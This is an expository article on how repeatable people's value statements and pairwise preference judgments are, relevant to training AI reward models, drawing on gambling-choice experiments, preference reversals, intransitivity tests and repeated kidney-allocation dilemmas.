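# Test-retest stability of elicited values and of pairwise preference judgments

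## Two ways of asking people what they value, and how repeatability is measured

Test-retest stability is the degree to which a person gives the same answer to the same question on two occasions. Psychologists expect questionnaire authors to report it. It has become a concern in artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on people's answers about what they want, and surveys for this purpose almost always ask each person each question only once (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*).

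People's answers about what they value take two main forms. In a pairwise judgment, a person chooses the better of two options, such as two AI responses or two patients waiting for a kidney. In a value statement, a person says what matters to them, in a rating, a ranking, a card sort or an interview answer. How consistently people repeat each kind of answer affects how far a developer can trust it as training data.

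*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses the case of a worried parent who tells a chatbot that their children are misbehaving and asks how to handle it. Suppose the chatbot drafts two replies, one recommending a firm rule with a fixed consequence and the other recommending that the parent first find out what is upsetting the children. A person who reads both and picks the second has made a pairwise judgment. If an interviewer then asks the same person what a good reply should attend to, the answer is a value statement, for example that it should attend to whether the children feel safe enough to explain themselves. In the study, a language model conducted interviews of this kind and condensed each into a values card, a short text listing what the person attends to when making a choice based on a given value.

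The choice shows which of two texts the person liked, but not whether they liked it for its advice, tone or length. The statement gives a reason, but it can be unclear which texts that reason favours. Developers have mostly worked with choices. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample probably overstates this tendency somewhat, because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works, some of which are founding papers of preference-based training.

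### From choices to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, that is, a model that assigns each response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The link between choices and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparison from 1952, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. For a prompt q and two responses a and b, with R for the score, it reads:

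P(a chosen over b) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 chance of being chosen. A gap of 1.39 gives the higher-scoring one a chance of 0.8, and a gap of 2.2 a chance of 0.9. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(R(q, chosen) − R(q, rejected)). Nobody has to supply a score directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and choices are independent across pairs and do not depend on the annotator. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

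Inconsistency alone is not among the violations. The formula yields probabilities, so if a person picks the gentle reply on Monday and the firm one on Thursday, the two replies have similar scores for that person. But pooling choices across annotators hides whether they waver or disagree. Suppose 80% of the choices in a dataset favour the gentle reply. Four annotators in five might always pick it while the fifth always picks the firm one, or every annotator might pick it with probability 0.8. The fitted scores are the same in both cases, but if the annotators were asked again, those in the first case would all repeat their choices, while those in the second would do so only 68% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the broader point that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", since the resulting score depends on who was sampled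 and on the modelling choices. A retest is the direct way to tell wavering from disagreement, but most preference datasets contain none because the same annotator rarely rates the same output twice, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*.

### Why a second answer differs from the first

Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who one day wants medical resources spread equally across a district's hospitals, and the next day wants them placed where they will treat the most patients, although nothing relevant has changed. They mention that the doctor's real preference may have shifted, or that a temporary mood or an unrecorded factor in the surroundings may have affected the answer.

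Test theory writes an observed answer as X = T + e, where T is the person's true value and e is random noise with an average of zero. *How many days are needed?*, a paper on activity trackers, notes that reliability presupposes measurement under unchanging conditions. Drift is a lasting change in T. It may have little to do with values, as when an annotator grows tired of a chatbot's house style, or it may be a real change of mind, for reasons the person would stand by. Klingefjord and colleagues treat this second kind of change as moral learning, which happens as people meet new situations and notice what they had overlooked, and they do not want an elicitation method to average it away.

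Separating noise from drift takes more than two occasions. If there is only noise, answers a year apart match as well as answers a week apart, but if there is drift, the match weakens as the gap grows. The order of answers also helps. Someone who faces the same choice in ten sessions might pick A in the first five and B in the last five. The order shows that they changed once, but a count of how often they chose each option would make it look as if they had tossed a coin each time.

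In both cases, asking the first time can affect the second answer. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which inflates measured stability. An interview can have the opposite effect. Participants in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues said they came out with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, which may well change their second answer.

Respondents may also have had no settled view to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on older survey research to distinguish a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering from whatever the question makes salient, from a non-attitude, which is an answer with no view behind it. They consider an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts to have a weak preference, and they think training on it can be defensible. They object to treating non-attitudes, or variation that follows wording and presentation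 order, the same way. A retest percentage alone does not distinguish between these cases.

A developer needs answers to be valid as well as reliable. An answer is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" every time. The annotator would do very well on a retest, but a developer who wanted emotionally supportive replies would be collecting the wrong judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A labeler could do this consistently too. Value statements can have a similar problem. Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can stand for several distinct values, such as careful phrasing for one person and speaking from the heart for another, so someone could endorse the word at every sitting while meaning different things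 by it. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* uses "reliability" for agreement between raters and "validity" for agreement with a gold standard. Researchers in medicine can sometimes check a rater against such a standard, but none exists for human values.

### Measures of repeatability

The simplest measure is retest agreement, the share of items to which a person gives the same answer on two occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, ten people judged pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Random answers between two options would match 50% of the time, so comparing agreement with 50% is more informative than comparing it with zero. On a seven-point rating scale, random answers would match only one time in seven, so raw agreement percentages from the two formats aren't comparable.

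Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces and agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), about 0.69. The same calculation applies to one person's answers on two days. When answers split evenly between two options, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is twice the observed agreement minus 1.

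When nearly all answers are the same, kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement, or even undefined. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use remembered preferences, two annotators checked whether 400 requests were answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they never rejected the same request. They therefore agreed on 391 of 400, nearly 98%, but kappa works out very slightly below zero because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. On another question both accepted all 400, which leaves kappa undefined. This example compares two annotators, but the same problem could easily arise when people are asked "is honesty important to you?" twice.

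For scores, as opposed to single choices, researchers usually report a retest correlation: the correlation, across people, between scores from a first and a second occasion. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, write reliability as a ratio of variances,

reliability = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²)

where σ_b² is the variance between people and σ_e² the variance of the error. The figure therefore describes a population as much as a question. With an error variance of 1, a group whose true scores have a variance of 3 shows a reliability of 0.75; a more like-minded group with a variance of 1 shows 0.5, although each member is exactly as steady. An ordinary correlation is also blind to a shift that everyone shares. If every respondent rates tradition one point higher the second time, the correlation is a perfect 1 and not a single answer has repeated.

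Reliability also limits how strongly two measures can correlate. Karvelis and Diaconescu give the standard formula, in which the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If value statements had a reliability of 0.75 and pairwise judgments 0.36, the two would correlate at only about 0.52 even if they reflected exactly the same underlying values. A weak correlation between what people say they value and what they choose is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that their statements are insincere.

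Studies that repeat a choice many times often report the dominant-choice share, the share of presentations on which a person picks the option they pick most often. Boerstler and colleagues call this response stability and give the example of a person who chooses one patient in 8 of 10 presentations and so scores 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but random choices average more than that because whichever option comes up more often counts as dominant. A person tossing a fair coin will average about 62% over ten presentations and 75% over two. A score of 80% also corresponds to less than 80% agreement between presentations. The ten presentations in the example make 45 possible pairs, and the choices match in 29 of them, or 64%.

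Last comes length. A composite score, averaged over several items, is usually more repeatable than any one of them, because independent errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula, in the notation of *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, predicts by how much:

ρ_n = nρ_1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ_1)

Here ρ_1 is the reliability of one item and ρ_n is the reliability of n items combined. Five items with a reliability of 0.36 each form a composite with a reliability of 0.74. According to *A standard for test reliability in group research*, the added components can be items, raters or retests, so the formula also applies to averaging repeated labels of one pair. The formula holds for parallel items, which measure the same thing equally well. *A Simple Model to Determine the Efficient Duration of Exams* notes that real test items often fail this condition.

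### Converting one figure into another

Suppose a person picks their favoured option with a fixed probability p each time, independently of what they picked before. Two answers match if both are the favoured option or neither is, so

retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. If the answers also split evenly between the two options on each occasion, kappa is 0.36.

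Every part of that supposition can fail. People may remember their first answer, so the two answers are not independent, and their views may drift, so p is not fixed. If there is a middle option such as "about the same", which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offered, people can also change their answer without reversing it. Kappa depends heavily on the even split. If everyone faces the same pair and leans towards A with probability 0.8, agreement is still 68%, but chance agreement is also 68%, so kappa is zero. The value of p may also vary between people and pairs. Agreement would also be 68% if 36% of the answers came from settled views that never change and the other 64% from coin tosses. The average chance of picking the favoured option would then be 0.68, not 0.8. A single retest cannot distinguish this mixture from uniform wavering, and the two call for quite different handling because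 most of the labels in the mixture carry no information.

Converting a retest correlation takes a different route. Imagine a trait with normally distributed scores, such as the importance a person places on tradition, and sort people into "high" and "low" at the median on both occasions. If r is the correlation between the two occasions, the chance that a person falls below the median both times is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, a result that Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces back to Stieltjes in 1889. By symmetry the chance of falling above it both times is the same. Adding the two gives

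retest agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the two sets of scores are jointly normal and both are split at the median, a correlation of 0.75 corresponds to about 77% agreement. A cut further from the median raises raw agreement because most people then fall on the same side both times, whatever the correlation. This conversion is meant for comparing published figures. Using it to analyse data would discard information, and Karvelis and Diaconescu ask researchers to avoid splitting continuous scores wherever they can.

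The table applies both conversions. Its last column gives the correlation that would produce the same agreement after a median split.

| Chance of picking the favoured option | Gap in Bradley-Terry scores | Retest agreement | Kappa, answers evenly split | Equivalent retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.54 |
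| 0.87 | 1.88 | 77% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 82% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The same level of steadiness can therefore be reported as 0.87, 77%, 0.54 or 0.75, depending on the research tradition. Small samples make results harder still to compare, and Vanbelle and colleagues report that agreement studies in their field rarely give confidence intervals. For 51 matches out of 75, a simple 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 79%, which includes the 77% that corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. The interval should be wider, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people.

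The most misleading comparison is between a composite score and a single answer. Suppose a hypothetical value scale has five parallel items and a retest correlation of 0.75. The whole scale's correlation converts to 77% agreement, compared with 68% for one judgment between two AI responses. But by the Spearman-Brown formula, each item alone has a reliability of 0.375, which converts to about 62% under the same normal assumption. The same answers therefore rank above or below the pairwise judgment depending on whether they are scored together or singly.

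## Choices between gambles: reversals, cycles and repeated trials

Researchers have asked people to repeat choices between gambles since at least 1951, so there is far more evidence on how steady these choices are than there is for judgments of AI responses. Gambles also make for a clean test because each consists of a few amounts of money and their probabilities, and a different choice the second time can't be due to a change in the options.

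### How often people switch

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked participants the same 100 pairwise questions on two separate occasions. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, list this study among seven experiments of this kind and report that switching rates of 15% to 30%, equivalent to retest agreement of 70% to 85%, are not uncommon. A person who picked their favoured gamble with a fixed probability of about 0.82 to 0.92 would show this level of agreement.

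In one of the seven, published by Loomes and Sugden in 1998, 92 people made each of 45 choices twice. In 40 of the pairs each gamble had some advantage over the other, and 676 of the 3,680 second choices (18.4%) differed from the first. In the remaining five pairs one gamble dominated the other, usually by offering a slightly higher chance of the best payoff and a slightly lower chance of the worst. People picked the inferior gamble in only 13 of 920 choices. Careless participants would have made mistakes in both kinds of pair, so most of the switching seems to come from having to weigh one advantage against another.

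Loomes and colleagues compare two models of this variability. In a Fechner model, each gamble has a fixed value for a given person, plus a new random error each time the person looks at it. The Bradley-Terry formula behind most reward models has the same structure. A Fechner model predicts many mistakes over dominated gambles, because those pairs mostly differed less in expected value (the average payoff over many plays) than the others did. In a random preference model, the person's attitude varies, perhaps from cautious to bold, and each choice follows exactly from their attitude at that moment. No attitude would lead someone to choose a dominated gamble, so this model predicts no mistakes there, which is close to what happened. Loomes and colleagues acknowledge that the Fechner model could still hold if people spot and discard dominated gambles before they compare anything.

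More recent figures are similar. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed people 50 pairs of gambles four times in one session. They dropped 11 participants who did poorly on the three pairs with a dominated gamble, and the remaining 155 gave the same answer in 80.7% of comparisons between any two rounds. Hey's earlier *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* used a larger version of the same set, and Spicer and colleagues put agreement there at 89.8%, for consecutive rounds only. This makes the two figures hard to compare, because agreement in the newer experiment fell as the rounds got further apart. Agreement was also higher for pairs that differed more in expected value. Showing the pairs in the same order both times made no difference, which suggests that the noise comes from the person and not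 from what they had just seen.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If a person can disagree with themselves on 18% of repeated choices, a mismatch between their answers to two different questions is not surprising. Preference reversals suggest something beyond noise only if they are more frequent or more one-sided than that inconsistency.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected values are $3.95 and $3.94. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they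 would sell it. No money was at stake. Their answers fell into four groups:

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Choices and prices disagreed in nearly 46% of cases, well above the usual switching rate, and the disagreements were almost all in one direction. People who chose the safer bet later priced the riskier one higher 83% of the time, while those who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these ratings were as high for the choices they later reversed as for the others, so indifference does not seem to explain the reversals.

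Lichtenstein and Slovic then asked whether errors alone could produce such a table. Suppose that on a proportion p of occasions people truly prefer the safer bet, that they sometimes report the opposite of their true preference when choosing, and that they do so at some other rate when pricing. Let a and b be the two cells in the top row of the table and c and d the two in the bottom row. Both error rates then cancel out, leaving

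p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The figures in the table give about 0.29 for p(1 − p), but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, its value at p = 0.5, so no value of p fits. Even in that closest case, the model requires b and c to be equal, and they were 42.5% and 3.1%. The same test rejected the error model in the other two experiments. This result rules out errors that are equally likely in either direction, but not a systematic tendency to overprice risky bets.

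In the third experiment, fourteen men received individual instruction and played the bets for money. Each man chose between the bets in every pair three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded him of his first two answers and invited him to change his mind. The men also priced the bets in three rounds. Six of them still reversed on every pair in which they had finally chosen the safer bet, and another five reversed on some of those pairs.

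The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of them out of it, if necessary by describing a money pump. Suppose a man prices the riskier bet at $6 and the safer one at $4, but would rather play the safer one. The experimenter sells him the riskier bet for $6, lets him swap it for the safer one, and buys that back for $4. The man has lost $2 and has no bet, and the same trades can be repeated. Six men changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about the money pump. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

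In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work with patrons of a Las Vegas casino. The patrons also reversed their preferences, on bets with both positive and negative expected value.

Economists had reason to doubt these reversals, because standard theory assumes that choices and prices express the same underlying preference. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Among other changes, they tied payments to decisions so that a careless answer could cost the participant money. The reversals persisted and were more frequent with incentives. Economists have since questioned the usual measure of reversals, so it is safer to conclude that incentives did not remove the effect than that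 they strengthened it. Collins and James (2015) describe the phenomenon as robust to the variations that Grether and Plott tried, but note that Cox and Grether reduced it in 1996. Cox and Grether used repeated decisions in a market setting, but their results were complicated and do not establish that markets generally eliminate reversals.

### Cycles among several gambles

A person can also be inconsistent within a single format by making intransitive choices, which form a cycle: A over B, B over C and C over A. Noise alone will produce some cycles. If a person ranks A above B above C and picks the better of any two with probability 0.9, which corresponds to the 18% switching rate, one pass through the three pairs will yield a cycle 9% of the time. Someone choosing at random would produce one 25% of the time. If each person judged each pair only once, a cycle is therefore weak evidence about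 that person's preferences.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles that noise could not explain. He started from a decision rule called a lexicographic semiorder. For example, an employer might care most about intelligence but know that test scores are imprecise, and so ignore any gap of three points or less and hire the more experienced applicant. This rule produces a cycle if the scores of applicants A, B and C rise in steps of three points while their experience falls. The employer prefers A to B and B to C for their experience, but prefers C to A for intelligence because C scores six points higher.

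The first of Tversky's five gambles, a, offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each subsequent gamble raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the payoff by 25 cents, so the last, e, offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A spinner on a partly black disc showed the odds, which made a difference of 1/24 easy to overlook. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who seemed prone to cycles, and showed them every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. He mixed the pairs with other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers.

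Six of the eight participants had cyclic preferences, where a gamble counts as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half the time. One participant chose a over b in 75% of presentations, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but also chose e over a in 85%. Another explained afterwards that he chose the higher payoff when two gambles were similar and the better odds when they were very different. He did not think this would lead to intransitive choices. The other participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

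#### Rankings that vary from one trial to the next

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their ranking is transitive on every occasion. They describe an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the closer of two venues. On Monday she teaches beside venue A, and her ranking by distance is A, B, C. On Wednesday it is B, C, A, and on Friday it is C, A, B. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

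Their test asks whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced a person's choices. Write P(x, y) for the share of presentations on which the person picks x over y. For any three options, such a mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

If x ranks above y 90% of the time and y ranks above z 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time. Whenever both hold, x ranks above z, so P(x, z) must be at least 0.8. The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. A second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. The second adviser's majority choices are still consistent, with A over B, B over C and A over C.

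Tversky's participant described above chose a over c in 70% of presentations, c over e in 60% and a over e in 15%. The sum, 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, breaks the inequality. But each proportion comes from only 20 choices, and the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so the excess could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities for this participant together and obtained a p-value of 0.34. Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using Tversky's gambles with updated payoffs and two new sets. One person violated the inequalities significantly, in both of the sets with cash prizes. Counting cycles would have been misleading, since some people whose choices fitted the model perfectly produced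 more cyclical triples than that person did.

A person can pass the test without having transitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and has the reverse cycle the other half. Every proportion is 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is below 1, so the person passes despite never having a transitive ranking. The test misses the cycles because proportions don't record which answers occurred together. Birnbaum, a psychologist who replied to Regenwetter and colleagues in the same journal, gives examples of the problems with testing both majority cycles and the triangle inequality.

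Later work has restored some support for Tversky. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of his task and find many people with majority cycles of the kind a simplified version of his model predicts. Majority cycles could also arise if each person's ranking was always transitive but changed between trials, so this result alone does not show that preferences are cyclical. Loomes and colleagues had people make each of nine choices six times and concluded that their preferences departed from transitivity in ways no account of error could explain. Economists have also used response times to infer preferences that choices alone leave uncertain, and in two existing datasets they found cycles that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can reproduce. Some people probably do have cyclical preferences over gambles designed to encourage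 them, though Tversky's own data are not enough to prove it. The experiments provide little evidence about how common such cycles are among ordinary options.

Whether choices are transitive has little to do with whether they repeat on a retest. Someone who applied the lexicographic semiorder without error would give the same cyclical answers every time, so retest agreement would be 100%. The adviser who always walks to the nearest venue would give the same answer on two randomly chosen days only 56% of the time.

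### Constructed preferences, or stable ones expressed with error

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed reversals to differences in how people price bets and how they choose between them. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare odds with odds and loss with loss. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The more the riskier bet's possible loss exceeded the safer bet's, the more often people chose the safer bet (correlation 0.82), but the difference in losses had no effect on prices. The ratio of the winning amounts correlated with prices (0.55) but hardly at all with choices (−0.03). One participant in the third experiment said that his assessment of the riskier bet changed when he saw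 it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Slovic later developed this into a general account of constructed preference, in which people often have no stored ranking to retrieve when they are asked a question. The main rival account holds that people have stable preferences and express them with some error in each answer. The economist Charles Plott proposed a version of this rival account in which people discover their preferences through practice and incentives, so their early answers are erratic and their later ones are more stable.

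The two accounts make similar predictions for a retest that repeats the same question. On the error account, people have a fixed favourite but sometimes choose another option by mistake, most often when the options are nearly equal in value to them. On the constructed account, the answer depends on how the question is asked, so repeating the same wording and layout should lead the person through the same steps to much the same answer. High agreement between test and retest is therefore compatible with either account. Their predictions differ when the second question takes a different form.

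Suppose a person chooses the safer bet 95% of the time and prices the riskier bet higher 95% of the time, independently on each occasion. Retesting either the choice or the price ranking gives 90.5% agreement, but the chosen bet is also the higher-priced one only 9.5% of the time. If both 95% rates were 100%, the reversal would be perfectly repeatable, and no number of retests within either format would reveal it. If the two formats expressed one stable preference with unbiased error, agreement between them would lie between the two retest figures.

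Lichtenstein and Slovic did not report retest agreement, but the 82% that Loomes and Sugden found for repeated choices allows a rough check of whether unbiased error could explain the reversals. In the first experiment, students chose the bet they priced higher 54% of the time. If their choices were as repeatable as those in the later study, errors could explain that figure only if their prices were close to random, with students pricing the bet they liked less higher about 44% of the time. Random pricing would put the riskier bet higher in about half of the cases, but the students priced it higher in 88%.

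A mixture of the two accounts fits better. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people take longer over choices that turn out to be part of a reversal. They explain this by noisy evaluation of the gambles combined with a systematic tendency to overprice. Slow choices usually indicate that the options are close in value, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the strong preferences that Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reported. If the explanation is right, people should also switch those choices more often on a retest, while the order of their prices should change less, even though the prices are more biased. The same could happen with people's values, since rating the importance of honesty on its own differs in format from choosing between two AI responses at least as much as pricing a bet differs from choosing one.

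Experiments with many repetitions also bear on Plott's version. Hey found that noise decreased with practice for some participants and stayed high for others. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, participants became more consistent with their own earlier answers during the session, as Plott would expect, but their choices came no closer to maximising expected value or to fitting expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. Instead, they relied increasingly on simple rules of thumb. They received no feedback on the outcomes of their gambles, so they had little opportunity to learn which choices served them well. Even so, their growing consistency may have come from settling into a habit during the task, and a developer who saw annotators become more consistent in the same way could not assume that they were getting closer to what they really wanted.

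## Moral choices repeated over days: kidney allocation and sacrificial dilemmas

Most people expect moral judgments to be consistent, but few mind if someone picks one bet today and the other tomorrow. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, imagines a friend who gives $50 to charity because he believes he has a moral duty to donate, then turns down another collector a week later because he believes he has no such duty. Most people would want to know what had changed. If moral choices rest on settled values, they should be more stable than choices between gambles. Researchers have tested this with hypothetical decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney and whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

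### Ten sessions of choosing between patients

Boerstler and colleagues asked people recruited online to decide which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, so a participant in Study Two could see the same pair 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They also included attention checks, in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life, and discarded any session in which a participant failed one.

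The patients in Study One differed in life expectancy gained, child dependents, past drinking and past crimes. In Study Two they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity. The analysis covers only people who gave at least half of the requested answers, which left 19 of 30 in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. The people excluded may have been less careful, so the published figures could well overstate how stable the general public's choices are.

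In each study, Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the repeated pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide people. The uncontroversial pairs in Study Two had dominant-choice shares of 99.0% to 99.6%. In two of them, one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every feature. People also hardly ever chose gambles that were dominated in this way. The controversial pairs in Study Two had shares of 85.8% to 87.9%. In Study One, only one of the three controversial pairs really divided people, and its share was 89.7%. Accidental choices explain little of this inconsistency, because when people were asked to confirm each choice in Study Two, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

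Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. On a single controversial pair, the share of the time that a person gave their more common answer ranged from 50% to 100%.

### How often two answers differ

A dominant-choice share of 87% does not mean that a second answer would differ from the first 13% of the time. If everyone departs from their usual choice with probability 0.13, the chance of a mismatch is 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%. It is lower if some people waver more than others. With q for the average rate of departure and s for its standard deviation between people,

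average chance that two answers differ = 2 × [q(1 − q) − s²]

The standard deviation in Study Two was about 0.14, which lowers the figure to about 19%. This estimate treats the observed shares as true probabilities. Counting mismatches only between separate presentations would raise it by about one percentage point.

The table shows the formula's results for the three controversial pairs in Study Two. The last column estimates how often two people would answer differently, based on the overall split.

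| Years of life gained (patient A, patient B) | Split of all choices (A, B) | Dominant-choice share | Same person's answers differ | Different people's answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 20 | 63%, 37% | 85.8% | 20% | 47% |
| 10, 20 | 53%, 47% | 86.4% | 19% | 50% |
| 5, 10 | 72%, 28% | 87.9% | 17% | 40% |

In the second pair, patient A has an elderly dependent, has waited longer and is underweight. Patient B has no dependents, could work longer hours and is obese. Most people leaned clearly towards one patient or the other, but they disagreed about which, so the pooled choices split 53% to 47%. A developer who saw only the pooled choices might wrongly conclude that people have no real preference.

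Retest agreement on the controversial pairs was therefore about 81%, almost the same as the 82% that Loomes and Sugden found for gambles. Hard choices about life and death do not seem to be more repeatable than choices between gambles, at least when the patients are fictional and the choices have no consequences.

Boerstler and colleagues report in their abstract that participants changed their responses to controversial pairs 10 to 18% of the time. Their tables support only 10 to 14%, and these percentages measure how often participants departed from their usual answer, not how often their answer changed from one time to the next.

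The same caution applies to a larger study. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between patients described by eight features, again with 60 comparisons a session and six pairs repeated twice in each. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, they analysed the 404 who completed three to five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% for the easiest pairs to 20% for the hardest. The text defines response stability as the fraction of responses that deviate from the dominant one, but the formula divides the number of dominant responses by the total. Only the formula fits the reported range of 0.5 to 1, so an instability of 20% means that people departed from their usual choice on 20% of presentations.

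If everyone departed from their dominant choice 20% of the time, two answers to the same pair would differ 32% of the time. If 40% of people chose at random and the rest never changed their answer, average instability would still be 20%, but two answers would differ only 20% of the time. The true rate of differing answers should lie between these extremes for the hardest pairs, and between 6% and 11% for the easiest. Both ranges are probably a little low because participants saw each pair only six to ten times. Over six presentations, even a person choosing at random would have an average dominant-choice share of about 66%, rather than 50%.

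### Close calls

People do not seem to change their answers because they rush. In Study Two, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice than over answers that matched it. For the pair in which the patients would gain 10 and 20 years, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the uncontroversial pairs differed on all five features and that pair still had a share of 99.0%.

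A better explanation is that the person choosing valued the two options about equally. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, which gave every feature a weight and every patient a priority score. On controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when the two scores were further apart (correlation 0.43). However, the model's data included the repeated pairs, so anyone who split their answers evenly on a pair would have moved the two patients' scores closer together.

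Keswani and colleagues avoided this circularity by estimating the weights from the other comparisons, and they still found less stability on pairs with closer scores. But a person who answers erratically gets small weights, which makes every pair look like a close call for that person. Their regression allows for some people being less stable overall, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. They also found that people who took more features into account were less stable.

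Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person may be indifferent between two patients with similar scores, and switching between them would then reflect no change in values. But these close calls are also the most informative choices for a developer. Everyone agrees on the easy pairs, so only the hard ones show how much waiting time a person would trade for a year of life.

### Noise, drift and simpler rules

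Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's priorities changed between sessions by training a separate model on each session's answers and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, models from two sessions of the same participant made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs. As a baseline, the researchers applied a fixed set of rules (waiting time first, then dependents, and so on) to the same scenarios without error and trained models on those answers. These models made the same prediction for 88.6% of pairs, short of 100% because one session contains too few answers to determine a decision rule.

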